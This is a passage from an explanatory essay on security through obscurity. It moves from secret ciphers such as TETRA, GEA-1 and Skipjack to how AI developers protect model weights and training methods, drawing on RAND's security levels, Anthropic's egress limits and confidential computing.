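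GEA-1 shows how hard a design is to withdraw. ETSI banned it from new phones in 2013, but when Beierle and colleagues tested a range of phones from 2016 to 2018, including an iPhone XR and a Samsung Galaxy S9, every one still supported it. None of the 100 operators in a survey they cite still used GEA-1, but supporting it still put phones at risk. An attacker with a fake base station could make a phone use GEA-1 with the key from an earlier session, recover that key and decrypt the earlier session, even if a much stronger cipher had protected it. The industry added a certification test in January 2021 to enforce the ban. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2021), whose researchers took part in the work, ETSI also decided that smartphones should drop the successor, GEA-2.

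### The open competition for AES

While ETSI's experts were designing GEA-1 in secret, NIST was choosing a replacement for DES in public. In 1997 it asked for ciphers that anyone could examine and use for free. It accepted fifteen entries, which the competing teams and everyone else then tried to break. When the designers of Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, presented it at a conference, cryptographers in the audience found an attack there within about a day. NIST named five finalists in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It issued the cipher as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

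Cryptographers have attacked AES since its design was published. The best known general attack on the full cipher, from 2011, reduces the effective length of a 128-bit key to about 126 bits. TEA1, whose design was kept secret, has an 80-bit key with an effective length of only 32 bits.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of openness. AES came later than A5/1, Crypto-1 and TEA1, when export rules were loosening, and it attracted more expert attention than almost any other cipher. Publishing a design doesn't make it safer if nobody studies it. For example, TETRA's protocol, the set of rules by which radios and base stations exchange messages, was always public, yet it contained one of the two worst flaws that Meijer and colleagues found. The flaw affects all of TETRA's ciphers, including the strong ones, and somebody could have found it years earlier without knowing any of the secret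 ciphers. The researchers suspect that the secrecy of the ciphers had put people off studying the rest of the system.

Murgatroyd used the same fact to defend ETSI, telling Zetter that none of the flaws except the one in TEA1 had anything to do with the secret algorithms. That was an overstatement, because another of the five flaws was in the scheme for disguising radios' identities, which was part of the secret suite. But he was right that publishing the ciphers alone would not have fixed TETRA.

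### TETRA since the disclosure

The researchers told ETSI about the flaws in early 2022. ETSI revised the standard that October and produced three new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, which it said could withstand key search. It kept these secret too. When Zetter asked why, Murgatroyd said that governments had strongly recommended it. He agreed that ETSI was free to publish them anyway, but said he did not know why it didn't. He also called obscurity "a way of maintaining security".

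ETSI changed its mind within months. Its members were due to vote on 26 October 2023 if they could not agree informally, according to Zetter's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*, and on 14 November ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish the algorithms. It explained that secret algorithms were common practice in the early 1990s, but that governments now rely on public ones such as AES, and that open scrutiny lets people find flaws before a cipher is widely used. Zetter's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* reports that the decision covered all seven ciphers and the key management specifications. Academics have since begun analysing the ciphers, starting with TEA3 in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

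Other parts of the system stayed secret after the standard's ciphers were published. Users who want more protection can add a second layer of end-to-end encryption, which was the obvious advice after 2023 for anyone stuck with TEA1. In August 2025, Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* reported that the same three researchers had examined a radio in which this second layer compressed its 128-bit key to 56 bits before encrypting anything. The layer used AES, but a public algorithm was no help when the vendor wrapped it in a secret procedure that weakened the key.

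### Designs that stayed secret

The designs of all five ciphers in the table became public, so, as with the conspiracies that Grimes studied, we cannot tell from them how many other secrets have been kept. The NSA protects some American government traffic with classified algorithms, and outsiders have no good reason to think these algorithms are weak.

The NSA designed the Skipjack cipher with an 80-bit key, and in 1993 the US government proposed to put it in the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that would let officials with a warrant recover the key. The design was classified, so the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it, and they vouched for it. The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, partly so that companies could write software versions. Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, but no one has published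 a practical attack on the full cipher, so a well-staffed agency can evidently design a sound cipher in secret.

As with TETRA, the Clipper chip's secret cipher, Skipjack, was sound, but the system around it was flawed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could defeat the part that gave officials access to encrypted communications, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. He did not need to know anything about Skipjack to find this.

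The NSA also has advantages that a card manufacturer lacks. It employs many cryptographers who can attack each other's work, and it can keep track of the devices and have leakers prosecuted. Even so, it does not insist on secret designs. In 2003 the American government approved AES, whose design is public, for top secret information. The record therefore supports only the conclusion that a design is unlikely to stay secret for decades in devices that anyone can buy, and that if its strength depended on the secret, its users will be in trouble when it comes out.

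That lesson concerns whether a design would survive disclosure. Petitcolas notes that Kerckhoffs's principle settles only that question, and not whether the owner should disclose the design. Designers have to treat the method as public while they create it, but they may still decide not to publish it. Secrecy seems to have done little harm to the TEA2 cipher itself. Kerckhoffs argued separately that ciphers should be taught openly.

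When Zetter asked, Murgatroyd was open to a compromise in which independent experts would study the secret ciphers and publish their findings but not the algorithms. The Skipjack review worked much like this. The drawback is that the public has to trust the owner's choice of reviewers. The government picked the five experts who reviewed Skipjack, and they did not reassure people who distrusted the Clipper chip.

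### When disclosure helps

Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to reconcile the cryptographers' rule with the military rule that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and defenders. Publishing a cipher helps attackers little if they would find it out anyway, and helps defenders a lot if reviewers then report its faults. Publishing a convoy's route helps attackers a lot and defenders little. Some disclosures, such as a warning about a flaw that many users have yet to fix, help both sides a great deal, and Swire suggests sharing these only with defenders.

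He then explains why the cryptographers are so often right about computers. Suppose a defender digs a pit and covers it with leaves. It may stop the first intruder, but the next will walk round it if he has heard what happened. The value of a hidden defence depends on five things: how well it works the first time, how many attacks there will be, how much attackers learn from each, how readily they tell one another, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. Mass-market ciphers do badly on almost all of these. Nohl's team could ruin as many Mifare cards as it liked at fifty cents each, without the owner of any card system noticing, and then tell everyone, while the owners could not change the cipher between attacks.

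Swire's model assumes that someone can estimate these effects and has a reason to act on them. But defenders seldom know what attackers already know. The party that decides also may not be the one that suffers, a problem Swire took up in a later paper. For example, the manufacturers of TETRA radios knew that TEA1 had only 32 bits of strength, but the power companies that relied on it bore the risk.

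Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, a system is equally secure whether its design is open or secret. In large systems with many faults, testers find the obvious ones first and the rest get steadily harder to find. In a standard model, after t hours of testing, the chance of finding another fault in the next hour is about K/t, where K depends on the system. Suppose that keeping the design secret makes each fault λ times harder to find for everybody. The owner's t hours of testing then find only as many faults as t/λ hours would on an open design, so the product goes on sale with more faults, and someone with full access would find them at a rate of λK/t. Attackers, who lack full access, work λ times more slowly, so they find faults at a rate of K/t, the same as if the design had been open.

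If λ is 10, for example, 10,000 hours of testing on the closed system find as many faults as 1,000 hours on an open one. The owner therefore leaves attackers ten times as many chances to find a fault, but they need ten times as long to find each one.

Anderson argued that the case for openness or secrecy has to rest on how real systems depart from these conditions. In the cipher cases the departures are large. ETSI's contracts slowed honest researchers but not spies, so λ was not the same for both sides. With TEA1 and GEA-1, the owner already knew of the flaw and did not intend to repair it. A cipher is also small, and one structural fault can be fatal, whereas the model describes big programs with thousands of minor faults. A company that gives its own testers full access to a closed design departs from the model in the other direction, because secrecy then slows attackers more than it slows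 the company.

Dusko Pavlovic, a computer scientist, defends some obscurity on principle in *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011). Shannon assumed an attacker with unlimited computing power. Modern cryptographers dropped that assumption and require only that breaking a cipher take more computation than any attacker can carry out. But Pavlovic argues that they still assume attackers will find any feasible attack that exists, when real attackers are limited in their ability to devise attacks as well as in computing power. He therefore treats security as a game in which neither side fully knows the other. The defender gains by hiding how the system works and by studying and adapting to what attackers try.

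A bank's fraud detection fits this description well. Its staff see every attempt, can change the rules whenever they like, and would be foolish to publish them. TETRA radios fit it badly, because an eavesdropper leaves no trace and changing the cipher takes years. Nobody can measure this kind of protection, either. A designer can calculate how long a search of 2¹²⁸ keys would take, but not how long it will be before someone capable tries to uncover the design. Nohl (2008) accepted that obscurity adds security in the short run but thought the lack of outside review does harm later. That is compatible with Pavlovic's argument if the defender can keep changing the system, but counts against it if the design has to last for decades.

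### Reverse engineering with AI

Pavlovic's argument depends on programming skill being scarce, and AI systems are making it less scarce. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reverse engineering. It recorded more than 109 hours of work by 24 novices and 24 experts, who analysed two programs without the source code, with and without a language model. With the model, novices understood the code about twice as fast, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained little, and the model's invented explanations sometimes misled people.

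In the same study, participants also recognised functions that implement well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster with the model's help. The gain could be smaller for secret ciphers, which are by definition not well known. But secret ciphers often resemble public ones. A5/1, Crypto-1 and GEA-1 all use the same kind of shift register. Models have also improved since the experiment, so its results may understate what current models can do.

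The study's participants started with the programs, whereas much of the work on TEA1 went into obtaining one. Meijer and colleagues had to break into the radio and extract an encrypted module from a protected chip, and the study does not measure whether AI makes that step easier. Ordinary software had already automated much of the work on Crypto-1 by 2008. Nohl and colleagues later wrote scripts that also traced the wiring, and in preliminary tests these correctly detected over 95% of the metal connections.

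AI can also look for faults for defenders. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted faults. They found 54 of the planted faults and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems had the source code, so they did not have to reverse-engineer the programs. A company could run the same kind of search on a secret design without showing it to anybody, which weakens the argument that secrecy prevents review.

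So far the evidence shows that it has become easier to analyze code an attacker already has, but it includes no measured fall in how long a deployed cipher stays secret. Easier analysis still makes the 23 and 28 years in the table a poor guide for anyone planning to rely on a hidden design today. TEA1 lasted as long as it did partly because few skilled people tried to extract it. Easier internal review would not have helped TEA1's users, since its designers already knew that the key had only 32 bits.

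## Can model weights be guarded like a key?

The makers of TETRA radios had to put a secret cipher in every radio they sold. An AI developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell only the answers. The customer sends text over the internet, the developer runs the model, and text comes back. OpenAI gave this reason for its own arrangements in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*: outsiders use its most capable models through such an interface, so the weights stay under its control. Nobody can buy the service, take it home and open it up, as researchers did with the radio that contained TEA1. (Some developers publish their weights, and then they have no secret left to guard.)

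Weights are also fairly easy to separate from the design. A developer can publish a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) and its training code without revealing the weights. Another company that runs the same code on different data will get different weights, much as two owners of the same kind of safe have different combinations. But stolen weights can expose part of the design. A safe's combination reveals nothing about how the lock works, whereas a file of weights reveals much of the architecture. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that it can also reveal some of the techniques used to make the model.

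### Why RAND singled out the weights

The most detailed plan for guarding weights comes from RAND, where Baran worked. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives two reasons for concentrating on weights.

Model weights are valuable to a thief because they are the product of everything the developer spent on computing, data and research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of these costs, but still needs hardware to run the model and the architecture, which they may be able to work out from the stolen file. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

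The other reason is that weights are easier to protect than the architecture or the training data. Many researchers have to know the architecture to do their work, and they can remember it when they leave. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, and hardly anyone needs to look at them, even though many people need to use the model. Much of the training data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

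RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine groups. Many are routine, such as guessing passwords or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others include bribing an employee, training a spy to apply for a job, and seizing the data centre by force. Two copy a model by studying its outputs rather than by taking its weights. The length of the list matters because a thief needs only one method to work. Guards at a data centre, for example, can't protect a spare copy that a researcher has left on a poorly secured server elsewhere.

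The experts then judged which attackers could use each method. They thought eight of the 38 were beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. RAND also warns against judging how dangerous an attack is by what it would cost to mount from scratch. An unknown flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an intelligence agency that already has one can use it again for very little.

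### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later called these levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel set for training methods. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Attacker | Staff and time | Budget | Some of what the matching level adds |
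|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | WSL1: access controls, logs, basic encryption |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | WSL2: weights only on servers, a check on all copies, outside testing |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million | WSL3: a few central copies, restricted interfaces, caps on access |
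| OC4: routine operation by a leading intelligence agency | 100 people, one year | $10 million | WSL4: isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware |
| OC5: top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | WSL5: a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

The budgets are rough upper limits for a single operation, and attackers also differ in resources and access. An OC4 attacker can draw on state resources such as intercepted communications and legal cover, and RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. An OC3 insider has far less money than a crime syndicate but already has inside access.

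RAND also makes weaker claims for the higher levels. It says a WSL3 system can "likely thwart" the attackers it is designed to stop, but only that one could plausibly claim a WSL5 system would stop most of the attackers it is designed for. In 2024 RAND considered WSL5 unattainable at the time and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought WSL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are best read as informed guesses, because few people have seen such attacks and those who have can rarely discuss them.

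WSL3 requires two independent layers of defence, WSL4 requires four, and WSL5 requires eight. A layer is independent if it should hold even after every other layer has failed. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing against a given attacker, two independent layers would both fail 1% of the time, and four would all fail 0.01% of the time. Real layers are seldom that independent, because one administrator may be able to switch off several.

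### Fewer copies and fewer people

Kerckhoffs would have recognised RAND's advice about who should hold the weights. At WSL2, researchers may copy the weights to other servers if the copies meet the same security requirements. At WSL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and anyone who needs another copy, for example to set up a new data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive.

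RAND would also allow 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through a channel that limits output. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret per year, the illustrative rate used earlier, a secret with 20 holders has a half-life of about seven years, compared with 17 months for one with 100.

The 100 people in the last group are hardly holders at all if the channel works, because they can use the weights without being able to take them away. This is an option that Kerckhoffs's officers did not have, since an officer with a codebook could always copy it. RAND describes three ways to provide it:

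- The security team reviews a small set of functions and allows no others. A public service might accept text and return text. Researchers who adjust the model get functions that pass numbers in and out of its first and last layers.
- Researchers run any code they like, but on a server that lets out very little data.
- Researchers work freely in a sealed room, on machines with no outside connections, and take no electronic devices in or out.

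The first option needs care because a function that returns any one weight on request lets a program copy the whole model by calling the function a trillion times. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings fail all three tests because they give the user full access to the weights.

Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others called such a cap unnecessary or unworkable. Caps protect more against careless or disloyal insiders than against an outsider who breaks into the server itself.

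### The protection that size gives

A cryptographic key is so short that a thief can send it anywhere in an instant. Model weights are much larger, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits a second, it takes about 18.5 days.

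The thief can shorten this by copying less data. Models still work reasonably well when each weight has only 4 bits instead of 16, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will copy the compressed version. Many large models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which are active at any moment, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

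| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 16 bits each | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 570 years |
| All weights, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 36 years |

The last column uses RAND's example limit for a server on which researchers run their own code. RAND suggests keeping the total data that leaves such a server in a year below 1% of the size of the weights. It also suggests treating the weights as at most a tenth of the size of the file when setting any limit.

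Another of RAND's suggestions fits badly with that target. It would give each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte of output, with perhaps 50 accounts in all, so the accounts together could release 600 gigabytes a year. A single dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to take the 500-gigabyte version, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only ten months. The quota is safe only if nobody can take over many accounts unnoticed.

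The size of model weights protects them only against theft over a network. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a shirt pocket, and RAND reports that robbers once overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and stole servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. RAND also acknowledges that size would no longer offer protection if much smaller models acquired dangerous abilities.

### How Anthropic limits outgoing data

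Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put some of this into practice. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes some of the more than 100 security controls the company had added. Most are established practice elsewhere. One that Anthropic called more unusual and experimental limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that contain weights.

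The limit works together with monitoring. A thief who wants to finish quickly has to use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's announcement, says the eventual aim is to set rates so low that an attacker could hardly remove the weights before being noticed, even after breaking through most other defences. In May 2025 Anthropic described the controls as preliminary and expected to reach that point "over time". It did not publish the rates. It reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It also said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

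The longer a developer takes to notice a thief, the lower the rate must be. At 10 megabits a second, a thief caught after two days has taken less than half of the 500-gigabyte version, but one caught after a month has taken all of it. RAND says that most intrusions by advanced groups go undetected for years, and against such a group only a limit like 1% a year would help on its own.

A public service cannot run at 1% a year, because it has to send answers to its customers. Suppose it sends out a million tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, or 32 megabits a second. At that rate, an attacker who could disguise the weights as answers could send out the 500-gigabyte version in 35 hours. The developer therefore has to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume. This may be part of why RAND's experts disagreed about rate limits. Some considered them extremely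 useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Anthropic also requires employees who need access to model weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time. These controls make an attacker who has taken over one account less likely to reach the weights.

RAND and Anthropic both include decoys among their security measures. A developer might place a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it. This is security through obscurity, since a decoy works only on attackers who do not know it is fake. Many of RAND's experts doubted that decoys work at all. Still, this use of obscurity is reasonable, because the developer can move the decoy at any time and the real weights are no less safe if an attacker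 recognizes the decoy.

### Where weights stop resembling a key

A developer can cut the number of people with access to the weights much more easily than the number of machines, because every machine that runs the model has to load them. Models run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. A common type from 2022 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them. A service that runs a thousand copies to keep up with demand therefore has the weights in the memory of at least 25,000 chips, often in a cloud company's buildings.

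*CloakLM* (2026) describes protecting weights in accelerator memory as a largely neglected problem. In one attack it considers, an accelerator not involved in running the model reads its neighbours' memory through the fast connections between them. The attacker does not need to run any code on the computer that controls the model.

Replacement is a worse problem. A developer whose weights are stolen can train another model, at a cost of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the stolen copy still works as before. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not get them back. RAND counts one or possibly two such leaks of models that were among the best of their time. The other possible case is a model from the French company Mistral, which confirmed in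 January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy.

Model weights are more like a message than a key in that a thief who has them already has what the security was meant to protect.

Developers regularly replace their models for other reasons, and this limits the commercial damage from a theft much as changing a key would, because a rival's stolen copy is out of date within a year or so. It does not prevent misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after its developer releases a better one. Anthropic worries mainly about misuse. A thief who runs the model on his own machines escapes the company's monitoring and safeguards, and can ask it as many questions as he likes.

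### Moving the secret into a short key

A developer can encrypt the weights and guard the encryption key instead, as with the company files discussed earlier. RAND asks for this even at WSL1. But ordinary encryption protects the weights only while they are stored or moving between machines. The model cannot run at a reasonable speed on encrypted weights, so the server has to decrypt them, and anyone who controls the server can then read them from its memory.

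Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It relies on what *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls a trusted execution environment, in which the processor shields a running program from everything else on the same machine. To protect weights, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key and puts the encrypted file on ordinary servers. It keeps the key in a tamper-resistant device built for the purpose.
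2. A server in a data centre starts a protected environment and loads the program that will run the model.
3. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of that program and signs it with another secret key, which is unique to the chip. This step is called attestation.
4. The device that holds the weight key checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches a program the developer has approved. If so, it sends the key in a form that only this environment can read.
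5. The program decrypts the weights inside the environment and passes them over an encrypted link to the accelerators, which block access by other software.
6. Only the approved kind of output, such as text, leaves the environment.

Anyone who handles or steals the stored copies has only an encrypted file, and the developer can change the key by re-encrypting the weights with a new one. The scheme follows Kerckhoffs's principle because the developer could publish the program and every step above without helping a thief.

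Confidential computing appears to slow models only a little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that the encrypted link slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7%, and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. Frontier models are probably much larger and run across many machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that protecting them takes more than placing a model inside a secure environment. Designers must also secure the loading of the weights and the traffic between machines, and still be able to see whether the system is working properly. In 2024, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. RAND made it part of WSL4 but judged that it was not yet ready for production. Cloud companies now sell it.

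Moving the secret into a short key also gives up the protection that the weights' size provides. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so under a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour it would leave in about a third of a second. The thief still needs the encrypted file, so the developer should keep limiting outgoing data and not treat encrypted copies as harmless. Changing the key helps only if the developer does it before the thief has decrypted the weights.

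Attestation is also limited because it confirms only which program is running, so the developer has to make sure that the program is safe. An insider who gets approval for a program with a hidden leak will receive the weights, and every signature will be valid. The developer therefore still needs a second person to review each code change.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

The scheme also depends on the chips. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI accelerators, introduced confidential computing in its Hopper chips. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), customers can move existing programs into the protected environment unchanged. This convenience makes the system more complicated, which gives attackers more places to look for a flaw and makes it harder to establish what the system guarantees.

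Academic teams have since physically attacked protected environments in Intel and AMD server processors. In work published in autumn 2025, they fitted a small device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost from about $50 to $1,000. Some teams recovered the secret key that a processor uses to sign its attestations. Both manufacturers replied that they do not promise protection against someone who can tamper with the hardware.

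That exclusion matters for weights, because the people who might tamper with the hardware include the cloud company's own staff and any spy among them. Even an OC2 attacker could afford the equipment, but would have trouble getting into the building. Forged attestations are a more general danger. Someone who extracts a signing key from one chip can imitate a protected environment on an ordinary computer, and the device guarding the weight key may then send him the key. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting signatures only from chips it has registered and that sit in buildings it trusts.

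Flaws of this kind are also slow to repair. If the weakness is in the way a processor encrypts its memory, the owner may have to wait for and buy a new generation of chips, as phone companies had to replace equipment to get rid of A5/1. Confidential computing still reduces the number of people who can get the weights, because taking over the server's operating system or copying its disks is no longer enough. But it doesn't exclude the chip's manufacturer or people with physical access to the machine. It therefore makes more sense as one of the four layers in WSL4 than as a substitute for the other three.

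### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's documents are unusually clear about which attackers it intends to stop. Its May 2025 standard is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with comparable resources. On RAND's scale, this roughly means protection against OC3 attackers but not OC4.

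Even that comparison is generous, because Anthropic also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, the people who hold the secret. It defines them as anyone who has access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND counts a senior researcher who steals weights as an OC3 attacker, so WSL3 is supposed to stop him. The two-person rule offers some protection against such an employee, but Anthropic did not claim it was enough and said it intended to strengthen these defences.

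RAND's WSL3 would also bar third-party services from accessing the weights, while Anthropic lets partners run its models if they adopt equivalent controls. Anthropic's staffing is close to RAND's standard, which is a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. Anthropic reported 5.2%, counting people in related roles.

Other developers describe their aims differently. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, recommends roughly RAND level 2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for those that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI's framework from the same year requires security controls for models that reach its "High" capability category but does not grade the controls by the type of attacker they should stop. Companies revise these documents often,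 and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the exclusions above describe its position when it introduced the controls.

None of these documents shows what level a developer has reached. Anthropic says outside auditors reviewed an early design of its controls. It also holds several standard security certificates, but these cover general practice, not whether a team of OC3 attackers could get the weights. In 2026, no outside body seems to have published an assessment of a leading developer's RAND level. A developer has some reason not to invite one, because a public list of weaknesses would help thieves until the developer fixed them.

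Other industries have found ways to check security without publishing everything. In a separate study of the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors, RAND concluded that a working system needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, verification and a means of enforcement. AI developers wrote the requirements in their frameworks themselves and mostly choose the auditors who verify them, a weakness the Skipjack review shared.

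## Can training methods be guarded like a key?

In July 2026, two years after its plan for guarding weights, RAND published a companion plan for training methods, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They describe what a developer would probably have to do to protect a given method against a given grade of attacker, and leave the developer to decide which methods are worth protecting.

These findings suggest that a training method makes a much worse key than a file of weights. The method is part of the design, many people have to know it, and a developer cannot replace it once it has leaked. A developer can still make its methods considerably harder to steal, but the cost rises steeply with the attacker's skill.

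### What counts as a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights broadly, as new know-how that materially improves AI systems, and they include the working implementation as well as the idea. Their definition excludes weights, raw data and computing power, and also anything already public, unless a developer has built it into something proprietary. Insights fall into three categories:

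- Some apply before or during the main training run. In 2022, for example, researchers found that developers with a fixed budget of compute had often been making their models too large, and would do better to train a smaller model on more text.
- Post-training insights improve a model after that run. One of them, low-rank adaptation, adjusts a model without changing its original weights. If a layer contains a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, almost 17 million in all, the developer leaves the grid alone and trains two narrow grids, each 4,096 by 8, whose product is added to it. The narrow grids contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.
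- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one at a time.

Every example in the study's appendix comes from published research, since nobody outside a company can list its secrets. The examples illustrate what a method is, but we cannot infer from them how big today's secret methods are or how many people know them.

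The study cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

### A secret inside the design

Publishing the training code reveals the training methods, though the weights stay secret. In Kerckhoffs's terms, a training method is part of the design. Anyone who maintains or improves the method has to know it, just as anyone who works on the safe has to know about the catch hidden under it.

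The settings, such as how fast the model should learn at each stage, are the part of a training method that comes closest to being separable. A developer could keep these numbers in a restricted file and let more people work on the rest of the code. This would protect a method whose value lies in its settings, but people working on the code could still learn any valuable ideas it carries out.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six characteristics. Four affect how hard an insight is to protect, and the other two affect how much a thief would want it.

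| Characteristic | What a developer should ask |
|---|---|
| Size | How much would a thief have to copy or remember? |
| Access | How many people need it to do their jobs? |
| Medium | Is it in code, documents, weights, slides or people's heads? |
| Observability | Can outsiders work it out from how the product behaves? |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models, chips and tasks? |
| Shelf life | How soon will it be obsolete, or known to somebody else? |

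Training methods are harder to guard than a key because more people usually need access to them. A small team can keep some methods to itself, but most are useful only if engineers and infrastructure staff can apply them. Methods for the main training run often have to be shared widely within research teams, because many people have to build and refine them.

Methods are also hard to guard because each one usually exists in several media at once. A thief who wants a training recipe may be able to copy the code, steal an internal document or talk to one of the people who devised it. For this reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to match each kind of insight with its own protection. Stolen weights can reveal methods too, so a developer has to protect its weights in order to protect the methods behind them. The two do not need the same level of protection, and a developer might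 reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

### Ideas that fit into a conversation

At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief would need 143 years to copy a compressed model with a trillion parameters. A 300-word description of a training trick is about 2 kilobytes and would take 18 seconds. The thief may not need the network at all, since someone can repeat 300 words in conversation.

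Participants in the study's workshop said that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Attention lets a model relate each word directly to the others, whereas earlier designs passed information along from word to word. It takes a few minutes to describe, and it changed the field. When the researchers coded the workshop discussions, they treated insights as ideas that one person could explain to another in a half-hour call. They concluded that an insight's value is not strongly related to how easy it is to defend, so a developer cannot assume that its most valuable methods will take the longest to explain.

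Other methods are much larger. A complete training pipeline (the software that prepares the data, spreads the work over thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail) can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. That is too much to memorize or pass on in conversation, but it is easy to copy. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines come to 2 megabytes, which would pass through a connection of 10 megabits a second in less than two seconds. Even the 400-kilobyte limit would delay the transfer by only five hours. A developer cannot count on noticing the transfer, so it has to stop the thief from reaching the files.

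A thief who gets the files may find them hard to use. The code will depend on the company's own chips, data and tools, and the people who run it will have learned things they never wrote down, such as which warning signs in a training run they can ignore. This tacit knowledge gives the developer some protection against a thief who has only the files, but none against a rival that hires those people. If most of the gain comes from one idea, a competent rival may also not need the whole pipeline, because its engineers can write their own code around that idea.

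Experienced researchers also know what does not work, and the workshop's participants counted this knowledge as valuable too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's spending gives some sense of what it costs. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, but said this excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief who learned the final recipe for a model would avoid the cost of the failed experiments behind it, though these would account for only part of that total.

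### What twenty experts thought

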